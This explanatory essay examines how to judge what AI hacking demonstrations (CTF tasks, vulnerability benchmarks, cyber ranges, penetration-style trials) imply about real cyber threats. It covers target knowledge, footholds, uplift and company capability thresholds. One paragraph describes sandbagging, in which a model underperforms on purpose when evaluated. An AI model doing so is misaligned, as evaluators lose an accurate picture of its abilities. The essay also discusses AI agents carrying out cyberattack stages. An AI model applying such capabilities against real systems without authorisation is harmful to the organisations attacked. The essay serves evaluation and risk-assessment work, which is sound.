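# What makes an AI hacking demonstration relevant to real threats

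## How hacking ability is tested in people and in AI agents

An AI hacking demonstration is a published test or trial in which an AI agent carries out some part of a cyberattack. AI laboratories, government institutes and security firms all publish them, and the results range from a solved puzzle to the takeover of a simulated company network. What a result implies for real attacks depends not only on the model but also on what the agent knew about the target, what access it started with, what instructions and help it had, and how realistic the defence was. Professional security testers faced much the same conditions long before AI agents existed. For example, a consultant who breaks into a bank's network using the bank's own network diagram has shown something different from one who starts with no inside information. The test formats and vocabulary that these testers developed apply fairly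 well to AI agents.

### The parts of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit uses a vulnerability to give the attacker something they should not have, such as private data or control of a machine. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, and some tests measure only one of them.

An attack on an organisation rarely ends with the first exploit. That exploit usually gives the attacker a foothold, meaning control of one machine or account inside the network, often one of little interest. The attacker then looks around, gains higher privileges and moves from system to system, which is called lateral movement, until something valuable is within reach. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008),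 describes most penetration tests as a search for combinations of vulnerabilities, because a combination can give more access than any single flaw.

A language model by itself only produces text. It can attack something only as part of an agent, in which the model runs commands and uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, prompts and sometimes sub-agents that do parts of the work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews published results on hacking puzzles, reports a larger gap between a bare model and a model in a scaffold than between one generation of models and the next. A hacking score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

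### Four formats, from puzzles to live systems

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, in which the player attacks a deliberately weak program or system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In a typical competition, teams work through a board of separate puzzles in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Success is unambiguous because the submitted string must match the flag. The designers have fixed nearly everything else: a flaw exists, someone has checked that players can reach the flag, and a well-made challenge has an intended path to it. Cybench, which AI laboratories often use, consists of 40 such tasks from past competitions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes them as professional-level, and testers can run them with or without intermediate steps to guide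 the model.

Some benchmarks replace invented puzzles with real past vulnerabilities in software that people use. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw in an open-source program by triggering it. The program may be large and messy, which makes the test more realistic, but the benchmark's designers still chose it and know it has a flaw because somebody has already found one. These benchmarks vary widely in how much room they leave for improvement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, a survey from August 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the best reported scores on three of them: 93 on CVE-Bench, 83.6 on CyberGym, and, on ExploitGym, only 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with a six-hour limit. The ExploitGym scores also show how much the time limit can affect a result.

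A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, built for practising or testing attacks and defence. An agent must complete several steps in sequence, and testers can give partial credit by placing flags along the route or by counting the machines it controls. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities in total, and eight networks resembling those of companies, with 156 internal machines in total. It covers both the break-in through a web application and what comes after, and its designers gave six AI systems matching prompts and budgets to make the comparison fair. Range designers usually decide how the machines connect, which weaknesses to include, where the attacker starts and whether anyone defends the network. In the common arrangement, which *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) calls "static", no defender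 is present and the network changes only in response to the attacker.

Penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a real organisation's systems to find their weaknesses, are among the most realistic tests. Nobody has planted a flaw, and nobody knows in advance whether a route to the valuable systems exists. This makes success harder to define. The client wants a list of weaknesses with a judgement of how serious each one is. The contract mainly sets which systems the testers may touch, for how long, and by what means. Because of these limits, even a live test imitates a determined attack poorly in some respects. NIST notes that testers work in a narrow scope and run short of time, and that organisations tend to avoid techniques that could disrupt their systems, whereas a criminal can take as long as necessary and use anything that works.

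### How professional testers record the conditions

Consultants classify tests as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much the tester knows about the target. In a black-box test, the tester starts with almost nothing. *Black / Gray / Crystal Boxes*, which the testing firm Bureau Veritas wrote for its clients, says the tester knows only the target addresses and the test shows what an average attacker with limited time and resources could do. In a white-box (or crystal-box) test, the tester also has the source code and knows the architecture. Grey-box tests cover the wide range in between. *Black box vs gray box vs white box pentest*, from the testing firm SecureLayer7, says that customers ask whether a test was black-box when they want to know how realistic it was, and that most engagements are grey-box. It also treats whether the tester has a working account as separate from what the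 tester knows. A tester may have an account but no documentation, or all the source code but no account, so a single colour can't describe both knowledge and access.

NIST distinguishes external from internal tests by where the tester starts. An external test starts outside the organisation's perimeter, usually from the internet and with only public information. In an internal test, the assessors play either a trusted insider or an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. They often receive an ordinary user's access, and sometimes an administrator's. Testers now commonly call this "assumed breach", because it assumes that some attacker will eventually gain a foothold. It is a sensible way to learn how much damage an intruder could do, but it doesn't test how hard it would be to get in. When the same people carry out both tests, they normally do the external one first, because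 seeing the network from inside would give them knowledge that a real outsider lacks.

Tests also differ in who knows they are happening. In an overt test, the IT staff know and consent. This kind of test is more common, costs less and is safer. In a covert test, only senior management knows. The testers must work slowly to avoid notice, and they typically use the most basic weaknesses they can find instead of cataloguing all of them. A covert test shows the organisation whether its staff would notice an intruder on an ordinary day. An overt test gives much weaker evidence about that, because staff who expect an attack are already looking for one.

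The 2010 edition of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, *OSSTMM 3*, distinguishes six types of test by what the tester knows about the target and what the target knows about the test.

| Type of test | What the tester knows of the target | What the target knows of the test | What the test mainly examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing in advance | Every detail | The tester's skill |
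| Double blind | Nothing in advance | No notice of scope or methods | The tester's skill and the target's readiness |
| Grey box | Part of the defences and assets | Every detail | The tester's skill, with an eye to efficiency |
| Double grey box | Part of the defences and assets | Scope and dates, but not the methods | The tester's skill and the target's readiness |
| Tandem | Every detail | Every detail | The target's protections |
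| Reversal | Its processes and security in full | Nothing of what, how or when | The target's readiness |

The everyday labels do not match this scheme neatly, so a reader who sees only the label can easily get the test conditions wrong. *OSSTMM 3* gives "white box" as another name for the double grey box test, in which the tester has only limited knowledge of the defences, while most consultants use the term for a test in which the tester has full knowledge. If a report omits the type of test, the manual says outside reviewers should treat it as blind, the type it ranks lowest as evidence of thorough security testing.

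Testing AI agents differs greatly from this tradition in its purpose. A bank hires testers to learn about the bank, whereas a laboratory puts an agent on a range to learn about the agent, using the range only as a measuring instrument. In the manual's terms, most agent evaluations test the tester's skill. They can do this well and still provide no information about any organisation's readiness, since a range without staff has no readiness to measure.

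Bank regulators have gone furthest in writing down conditions for these tests. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* set rules for what they call threat-led or intelligence-led testing. A specialist firm first studies who might plausibly attack the institution and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. The Bank of England says a "golden thread" should link the threats an institution faces to the tests it undergoes. Only a small control group inside the institution knows about the test, so it also measures how well defenders who have not been warned detect and respond to an attack. Under TIBER-EU, testers attack live production systems for at least twelve weeks, and there is no pass or fail. Large EU banks classed as significant institutions must undergo such a test at least every three years, according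 to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

TIBER-EU's approach to helping testers is its most instructive part for readers of AI demonstrations. When testers get stuck, either because time is short or because the defence has worked, the control group may grant a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system or information about it, so that the test can move to the next stage. The institution may also give testers information at the start. The justification is that real attackers can spend months preparing and ignore the law, which testers cannot do. The ECB therefore wants the information to be of a kind that an advanced attacker could have obtained.

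The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires a written plan that names the simulated attacker, the attacker's goals, the flags, the permitted and forbidden techniques, the prerequisites of each expected route, and the leg-ups that may become necessary, with deadlines. The testers' report afterwards lists the leg-ups the institution granted, so readers can tell what the testers achieved on their own and where they had help. A report that listed only the captured flags would hide this difference, and published AI results are often closer to that kind of report.

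### Why agent testing moved from puzzles to networks

CTF tasks were the natural first test for AI models because they are cheap to run, a computer can mark them, and for some years they were hard enough to be informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By October 2025 the best models were completing about half, and that year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

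Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with people by entering it in three live hacking competitions. It finished 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the hardest events of 2025, just behind the team then ranked third in the world and just ahead of the team ranked seventh. It came 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a prompt a few sentences long, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

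GPT-5 beat 93% of "active" teams at ASIS, but a team counted as active if it had solved at least one challenge, so those it beat probably included many casual players. The speed comparison is also loose. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on a cryptography puzzle that only 8% of teams solved, against a human median of almost six hours, but the human teams' time was counted from the puzzle's release, whether or not anyone was working on it. The result was still striking, but Reworr and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI systems still needed scaffolding and human guidance to chain individual exploits into a campaign.

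Within months, the easier competitions no longer measured anyone's skill. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a first-hand account by a tester who played at BSidesSF, a San Francisco event with easy to medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, sixteen teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process, so most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The tester, who finished fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place a year later.

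Fixed benchmarks have also become too easy for the strongest models. *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on the 35 of 40 Cybench tasks that Anthropic could run. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them at the first attempt, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about its strongest models. Researchers call such a test saturated. When two models both score 100%, the test cannot show which is better. Cybench can still distinguish between weaker models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open-weight models solved between 17% and 28% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each.

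Security firms reached a similar view, some of them earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that his team had written the tests off as "useless" by late 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater sells AI attack testing, so he has an interest in the claim, though the Cybench scores are consistent with it.

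By the summer of 2026, AI had not yet matched the best human hackers in competitions. In July, an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division of the finals of Codegate, a competition in Seoul, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). In August, the training company Hack The Box published figures on its own challenges. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that solve times were falling and more teams were completing every challenge. However, the best human team still solved more challenges than the best team using AI, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). Given how quickly BSidesSF changed, these findings may be out of date within months.

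Players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that in the hardest contests, models struggle most with kinds of puzzle that have few published solutions and with the internals of software whose documentation is poor or wrong, because they have little to learn from. Easier challenges tend to be small variations on ones that players have already written up in public. This suggests that a high CTF score reflects familiarity as well as skill, even when every task is new.

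The same account describes how professional penetration testing differs from a CTF. A CTF challenge has one goal, while a penetration tester searches a vast system for many possible weaknesses. Finding the flag proves that a CTF player has succeeded, but a tester's finding may turn out to be nothing, such as seemingly exposed data that the company meant to publish. Challenges are small, often a single program, while a client's code may contain millions of lines that the tester cannot run locally. The tester also has to explain to the client how much each finding matters. A tester who goes outside the agreed scope can do serious harm, while a CTF player who breaks the rules risks disqualification.

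Only some of these gaps would protect a victim. A criminal doesn't have to write a report or stay within an agreed scope, so an agent that is bad at both could still be dangerous. The open-ended search, the false leads and the size of real systems hinder an attacker as much as a consultant. A CTF also has no defender who might notice the attack and stop it. Include Security's comparison leaves out defenders, who may be the largest obstacle.

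Ranges were the obvious next step, since they test whether an agent can combine its skills across a network. They restore the search and some of the scale, but not necessarily the defender, and the easier ones have also started to saturate. *Cochise* (2026) describes a deliberately minimal scaffold on a standard practice network that resembles the badly maintained system of a small business. With each of two frontier models, the agent took complete control in three out of five runs. The paper suggests making such tests informative again by adding hardened networks, several stages and active defenders. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own ranges in April 2026. They had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI expected that environments of that kind would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It began building harder ones,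 and in December Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had already beaten the hardest.

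## From a test result to a claim about real attacks

A threat consists of an attacker with a goal, a class of targets and a set of means. Examples include a gang that extorts money from small firms with rented tools and an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden inside a power company for years. A demonstration is relevant to a threat to the extent that its result supports a claim about that threat, and the support is strong when the result would have been unlikely if the claim were false. The same result can therefore be much more relevant to one threat than to another. An agent that takes over a badly maintained office network provides good evidence about what the gang could do, but very little about what the intelligence service could do.

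Claims about threats also differ in whether they concern capability, uplift, likelihood or harm. Capability is what an agent can do under stated conditions. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the AI than with the means they already have. Likelihood is how often attackers will try and succeed in a given period, and harm is the damage they cause. Running an agent against a test system measures only capability. The other three depend on facts that the test system doesn't contain, such as how many gangs there are and whether their victims keep backups.

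*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack. In its simplest version, the model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. AI could raise any of these numbers. The paper calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to reach bigger or better defended victims "target uplift". A hacking test mainly provides evidence about the chance of success. But an agent no more skilled than today's criminals could still multiply the damage if it let each of them attack ten times as many firms.

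### Five premises

Suppose a laboratory reports that its agent took over a test network, and a reader concludes that criminals could use the agent to take over real companies. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

- The agent itself produced the result.
- A real attacker could have the same starting conditions.
- The test target resembles the attacker's real targets.
- The step that the agent completed is one that holds attackers back.
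- The AI adds to what attackers can already do.

If one of them fails, the result may still support a narrower claim.

Doubts about whether the agent produced the result usually concern human help or the model's memory of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, recalled a different flaw from its training and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out human help, OpenAI ran separate trials in which its experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results but couldn't offer ideas or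 steer the research. This is a good precaution if the claim is about an agent working alone. If the experts had steered the research, the result would have been evidence about a skilled attacker working with an AI, which is also a realistic threat, but not about a novice.

The starting conditions include access to the model as well as to the target. The benchmark results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, which is meant for defensive work, rather than from the ordinary product. A criminal would have to get past the product's safeguards, obtain privileged access or wait for a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of the software it attacked. This is realistic for open-source programs, whose code anyone can download, but few outsiders have the source code of a bank's internal payment system. Real attackers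 may also have advantages that a test agent lacks, such as stolen passwords or months to prepare. The premise therefore requires only that some plausible attacker could have the same conditions.

Small differences in a target can decide whether an attack on it works. In one of OpenAI's trials, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first run alone could not have shown that the attack would work on the released version. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a successful attack on part of a browser, but the test ran with the sandbox, the layer that confines malicious pages, switched off. Irregular notes that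 a complete attack under ordinary settings would also need a way out of the sandbox. A headline saying that AI can break into browsers would therefore be fair for OpenAI's second run but misleading for Irregular's test.

An agent may also excel at a step that was never the attacker's main difficulty. On Irregular's set of small, separate challenges, Astra had a higher average success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% versus 85%) and in simulated network attacks (100% versus 94%), but was barely better at evading detection (52% versus 51%). This is a real improvement for an attacker whose victims have no security staff, since evasion hardly matters there, but it may change little for one whose attacks usually end when somebody notices them.

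Public warnings about AI hacking often leave out steps in the argument. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". The warning did not explain how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. Martin's objection shows that the argument is incomplete, not that the outcome is impossible. Defending the warning would require evidence for each missing step.

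Uplift depends on what one compares the AI with. Free tools already automate many attacks on old, unpatched flaws, and an agent that does the same at the same cost adds nothing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies a "net new" test to the risks it tracks most closely. The outcome must be one that the same kind of attacker could not have achieved, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most company frameworks instead compare a new model with the AI already available, and warns that this can gradually normalise an intolerable risk. For example, if five successive models each make attackers 20% more productive than the last, no single release looks dramatic, yet attackers end up about two and a half times as productive as they began.

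Uplift also varies with the person using the AI. An expert may save a few days on work they could have done anyway, while a novice may gain an ability they never had. The score of an agent working alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without the AI.

### Why penetration-testing habits mislead

Professional testers rightly accept network diagrams, accounts and footholds from their clients, because the client wants to know how weak its systems are. A flaw found with the help of a diagram is just as real as one found without it, and the help leaves the tester more time to find others. Labels such as "white-box" and "assumed breach" describe which questions the test covered and aren't regarded as admissions of cheating.

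When the question is how capable the attacker is, the same help limits what a result can show. If testers tell an agent which machine is vulnerable, the result can't show whether the agent would have found that machine. If they give it a foothold, the result can't show whether it could have broken in. AISI's ranges, for example, begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so even a perfect score doesn't show how often the agent could get that far.

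Every result depends on both the attacker and the target, so learning about one requires knowing the other. A bank knows roughly how good its consultants are, so it would be alarmed if they broke in easily. A laboratory testing an AI agent needs to know how hard its test range is, because an easy win may reveal little about the agent if many weaker ones might have won too.

A test can legitimately give the agent help if the claim states that help. "Once inside a network like this one, the agent can take it over" is a useful conclusion, but it is a mistake to leave out "once inside a network like this one" when repeating the result.

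### What "a floor, not a ceiling" can mean

Researchers often describe a test result as a floor on an agent's ability, because a single genuine success proves that the agent can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. A better scaffold, a clearer prompt or a larger budget might have changed the result. The agent might also have failed by chance. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, so even a long series of failures doesn't rule out an ability that a patient attacker would find useful.

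AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview give two reasons for caution in interpreting a model's failures. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also stopped each run on its ranges at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

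A model might also perform below its ability in a test. Researchers call this sandbagging when the gap comes from how the model responds to being evaluated. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

If skilled testers try many approaches with generous budgets and the agent never comes close, an ordinary criminal is less likely to succeed with the same agent soon. But these failures can't justify certainty, and companies have to decide what to do without it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber level OpenAI defines. OpenAI tightened its security and paused some work on that basis. Less than four weeks later, it had gathered more evidence and concluded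 that the model did meet the threshold. This conclusion required a demonstrated ability, whereas the earlier announcement required only that OpenAI's tests had not ruled one out.

A test result is "a floor, not a ceiling" only for what the agent can do under the conditions of the test. The agent might achieve less in a real attack, where it might have no foothold and somebody might be watching. The same result can underestimate the agent's ability because the budget was small and overestimate the threat because the target was poorly defended. If the agent had memorised the solution, the result doesn't establish a minimum level of skill with new problems either.

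It also matters whether the floor refers to the best attempt or a typical one. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Nine out of ten is more relevant for an attacker who can fail undetected and try again, while 59% is more relevant for one who gets only one chance before the victim raises the alarm.

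### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Most AI companies use thresholds to turn results like these into decisions about releasing their models. OpenAI's framework has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A hardened target is patched, carefully configured and protected by security tools.

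A model can reach "Critical" in two ways. The first is to find and develop, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". High and Critical differ in degree, and the line between them isn't entirely clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. That sounds much like the first way to reach Critical, except that it omits "many" and "without human intervention".

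The Critical threshold specifies how well protected the target is and how little instruction the model gets. It does not specify whether the model starts with a foothold, who is using it, or whether anyone is defending the target during the attack. A system can be fully patched and still have nobody monitoring it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes Astra's rating more plainly and adds that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access", an important qualifier that people could easily omit when repeating the claim.

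The evidence for rating Astra as Critical is strong on finding and exploiting new flaws. In addition to its results in the browser trial, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tested a wider range of targets, with 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the threshold's other route, reporting that in December Astra took over a better protected simulated network with no planted way in.

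Yet Irregular wrote that it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its hardest category. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently, since the term has no agreed meaning. The results may also differ because OpenAI's trials allowed web access and up to 64 sub-agents, while Irregular worked in sandboxes without the public internet. The Critical rating would stand under either explanation, but it doesn't show that the model can defeat every well-protected system.

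Jackson and colleagues criticise such thresholds more generally. Companies treat them as yes-or-no cut-offs, although both a model's behaviour and the resulting risk are probabilistic. Words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation, and it's often unclear whether the imagined user is a novice or an expert. A few companies are more specific. Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take human expert teams at least a month to find. Such figures can still be hard to measure, but they make disagreements more precise.

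OpenAI could fairly reply that a threshold is meant to trigger precautions, not to forecast attacks. A model that reaches Critical needs strong safeguards even during development, and it makes sense to require them before anyone knows how attackers would use the model. The framework's larger concern is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To connect Astra to harm on that scale, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and asked whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort each would require. Those questions are about uplift, but the cyber results OpenAI published are only indirect evidence of it, because they mostly compare Astra with an earlier model rather than with attackers who have no AI.

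### Google DeepMind's bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start from real attacks and work back to the tests. Their framework centers on bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require especially large amounts of effort or money. They argue that complex attacks have been rare partly because some stages take months of expert work, so AI would increase the danger most by making those stages easier. Making an already easy stage easier would matter much less.

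The method has four steps. The researchers first chose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing and malware. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge each stage of an attack had required. Next, they designed tests aimed at those bottlenecks. The last step combines the results into a score for how much a model could reduce the time, effort and knowledge the attacks require.

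The trial of the framework used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far behind the frontier, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's tests, Astra always succeeded at exploitation but succeeded about half the time at evasion. The tests were different, so the results don't establish a trend, but they suggest that the stage where AI helps least can change within two years. Anyone using the framework would have to keep revising it.

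The bottleneck approach directly addresses whether a test covers the step that holds attackers back, which the wording of OpenAI's threshold leaves mostly to judgement. It also has weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the cost of each stage is subjective and depends on the context. They wanted tests with noisy data and active resistance, but most of the tests they ran resembled CTF tasks, with a limit of 30 commands each. Records of past attacks show where people struggled before they had capable AI, but they may not reveal attacks that nobody attempted because human labour made them too expensive.

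### An invented example

A test result can mean very different things depending on the threat, as an example with made-up numbers shows. In this example, a gang uses an AI agent against companies of a certain kind.

| Step | Probability | What the probability assumes | Expected number from 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a foothold | 5% | The gang tries the target | 50 |
| It takes over the whole network | 30% | It has a foothold and nobody responds | 15 |
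| It escapes the defenders' response | 50% | The attack would have succeeded if nobody had responded | 7.5 |

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.30 by 0.50 gives 0.0075, or 0.75%. The gang will almost certainly fail if it wants to break into one particular company, but if it will accept any victim and can try 1,000 companies cheaply, it should expect about 7.5 victims. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting at least one is above 99.9%. If the companies all use the same product, one patch could protect most of them. The average might still be 7.5, but the gang would be more likely to get either no victims or a very large number.

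All three figures are conditional probabilities, so each holds only if its assumption does. An assumed-breach test on an undefended range would measure the 30%, which could be reported as "the agent takes over 30% of company networks". That is forty times the chance for a company the gang actually targets. The assumptions also make it risky to use numbers from other sources. A security team that stops 90% of all intrusions might stop far fewer of those skilled enough to reach the last step, because less skilled intrusions are easier to catch.

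The example also shows that attackers have more to gain from improving at the bottleneck, the step where they usually fail. An agent that performed perfectly on the range would raise the middle figure from 30% to 100%, and the gang's expected victims from 7.5 to 25. If the agent instead gained a foothold at every company, with the other figures unchanged, the expected number would be 150.

The uplift also depends on what the gang could do without the agent. Suppose it could have tried only 100 companies, with a 0.5% chance of success at each, for an average of half a victim. The agent increases that average fifteenfold. Better attacks account for a factor of 1.5 and more attempts for a factor of 10, but no test of the agent's skill would show the increase from more attempts.

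### Risk as a network of probabilities

Real attacks involve many more steps, and the steps affect one another. A company that neglects its updates is probably easier to break into and easier to take over afterwards. Jackson and colleagues propose handling this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has a set of possible states, and for most nodes the probabilities of those states depend on the states of the nodes that point to them. In the gang's case, a node for how well a company maintains its systems could point to both the foothold and the takeover. When new evidence arrives, such as a better test score or a wave of real attacks, the network updates every probability connected to it.

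The advantages of this approach over a threshold are that it can combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and that it shows which assumption affects the answer most. Jackson and colleagues sketch how it could work for AI-assisted phishing, with nodes for factors such as how convincing the messages are, how many are sent and how well countermeasures work. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats that help them sell products. There is also no record of "intolerable" AI cyber risks to check such a network against. Even an accurate network couldn't determine how much risk society should accept.

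Murray and colleagues had already built such networks for nine types of attack. They asked experts to estimate how a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, would change each factor in the risk. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage compared with attackers who used little or no AI. No single factor explained the increase, and AI appeared to improve the quality of attacks as well as increase their number.

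These results are better evidence that the method can work than that any particular figure is right. Only nine human experts gave estimates, and only for one type of attack. Language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other types. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for the probability that a step succeeds, so the least certain inputs were largely the ones that hacking tests don't measure. Cybench is now saturated, so a network that depends on it can no longer reflect the best models' progress. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

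A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), points out that the results also depend on the evaluations being accurate. If a benchmark score reflects memorised answers or an unrealistic foothold, the error will carry through to the network's estimate of the damage. As a check, the paper suggests publishing the network's predictions before researchers run an uplift study, then comparing them with how much the AI helped.

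## What the agent knows about the target

Target knowledge is what an agent knows about a target before it starts. It doesn't include access to the target or advice on method. It largely determines which skill a test measures. An agent that knows nothing about the target must find a weakness and then exploit it, while an agent given a description of the weakness only has to exploit it.

### From an address to the exact place

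The table orders the degrees of target knowledge roughly from least to most.

| The agent knows | It still has to | Who could know this in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only an address | Find out what runs there, whether any of it is weak, and how to exploit the weakness | Anyone |
| That a weakness exists somewhere | Find the weak machine and its flaw | Someone who has heard about an earlier break-in |
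| Which machine or website is weak | Find the flaw | Someone who has noticed outdated software there |
| The source code | Find a flaw in the code, if it has one | Anyone, for open-source software; otherwise mainly insiders and thieves |
| A description of the flaw, or the patch that fixes it | Work out how to trigger and exploit the flaw | Anyone, once the flaw is public |
| The exact place of the flaw in the code | Recognise what is wrong there and exploit it | Anyone who has studied the patch or already found the flaw |

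The degrees of knowledge don't strictly build on one another. An agent can have a program's source code without knowing whether the program has a flaw, or know that a website is vulnerable without seeing its code.

Merely knowing that a weakness exists helps an agent considerably. Someone examining a system that may have no flaws has to decide when to give up, and whether an apparent flaw is real. An agent that knows there is a flaw can treat every dead end as a sign to look elsewhere. Nearly all benchmarks provide this knowledge, because a task without a solution is hard to score.

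An agent can learn about its target from the testers, from the model's training or from public sources. Testers can leave their own knowledge out of the prompt and block searches by disconnecting the agent from the internet, but they can't easily remove what the model remembers. A result that depends on information from the testers is realistic only if some attacker could have had that information too. Any attacker can look up what is on the public web. Anyone using the model also benefits from what it remembers, but this helps only against flaws that were public before its training ended.

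### The 2024 experiment on known flaws

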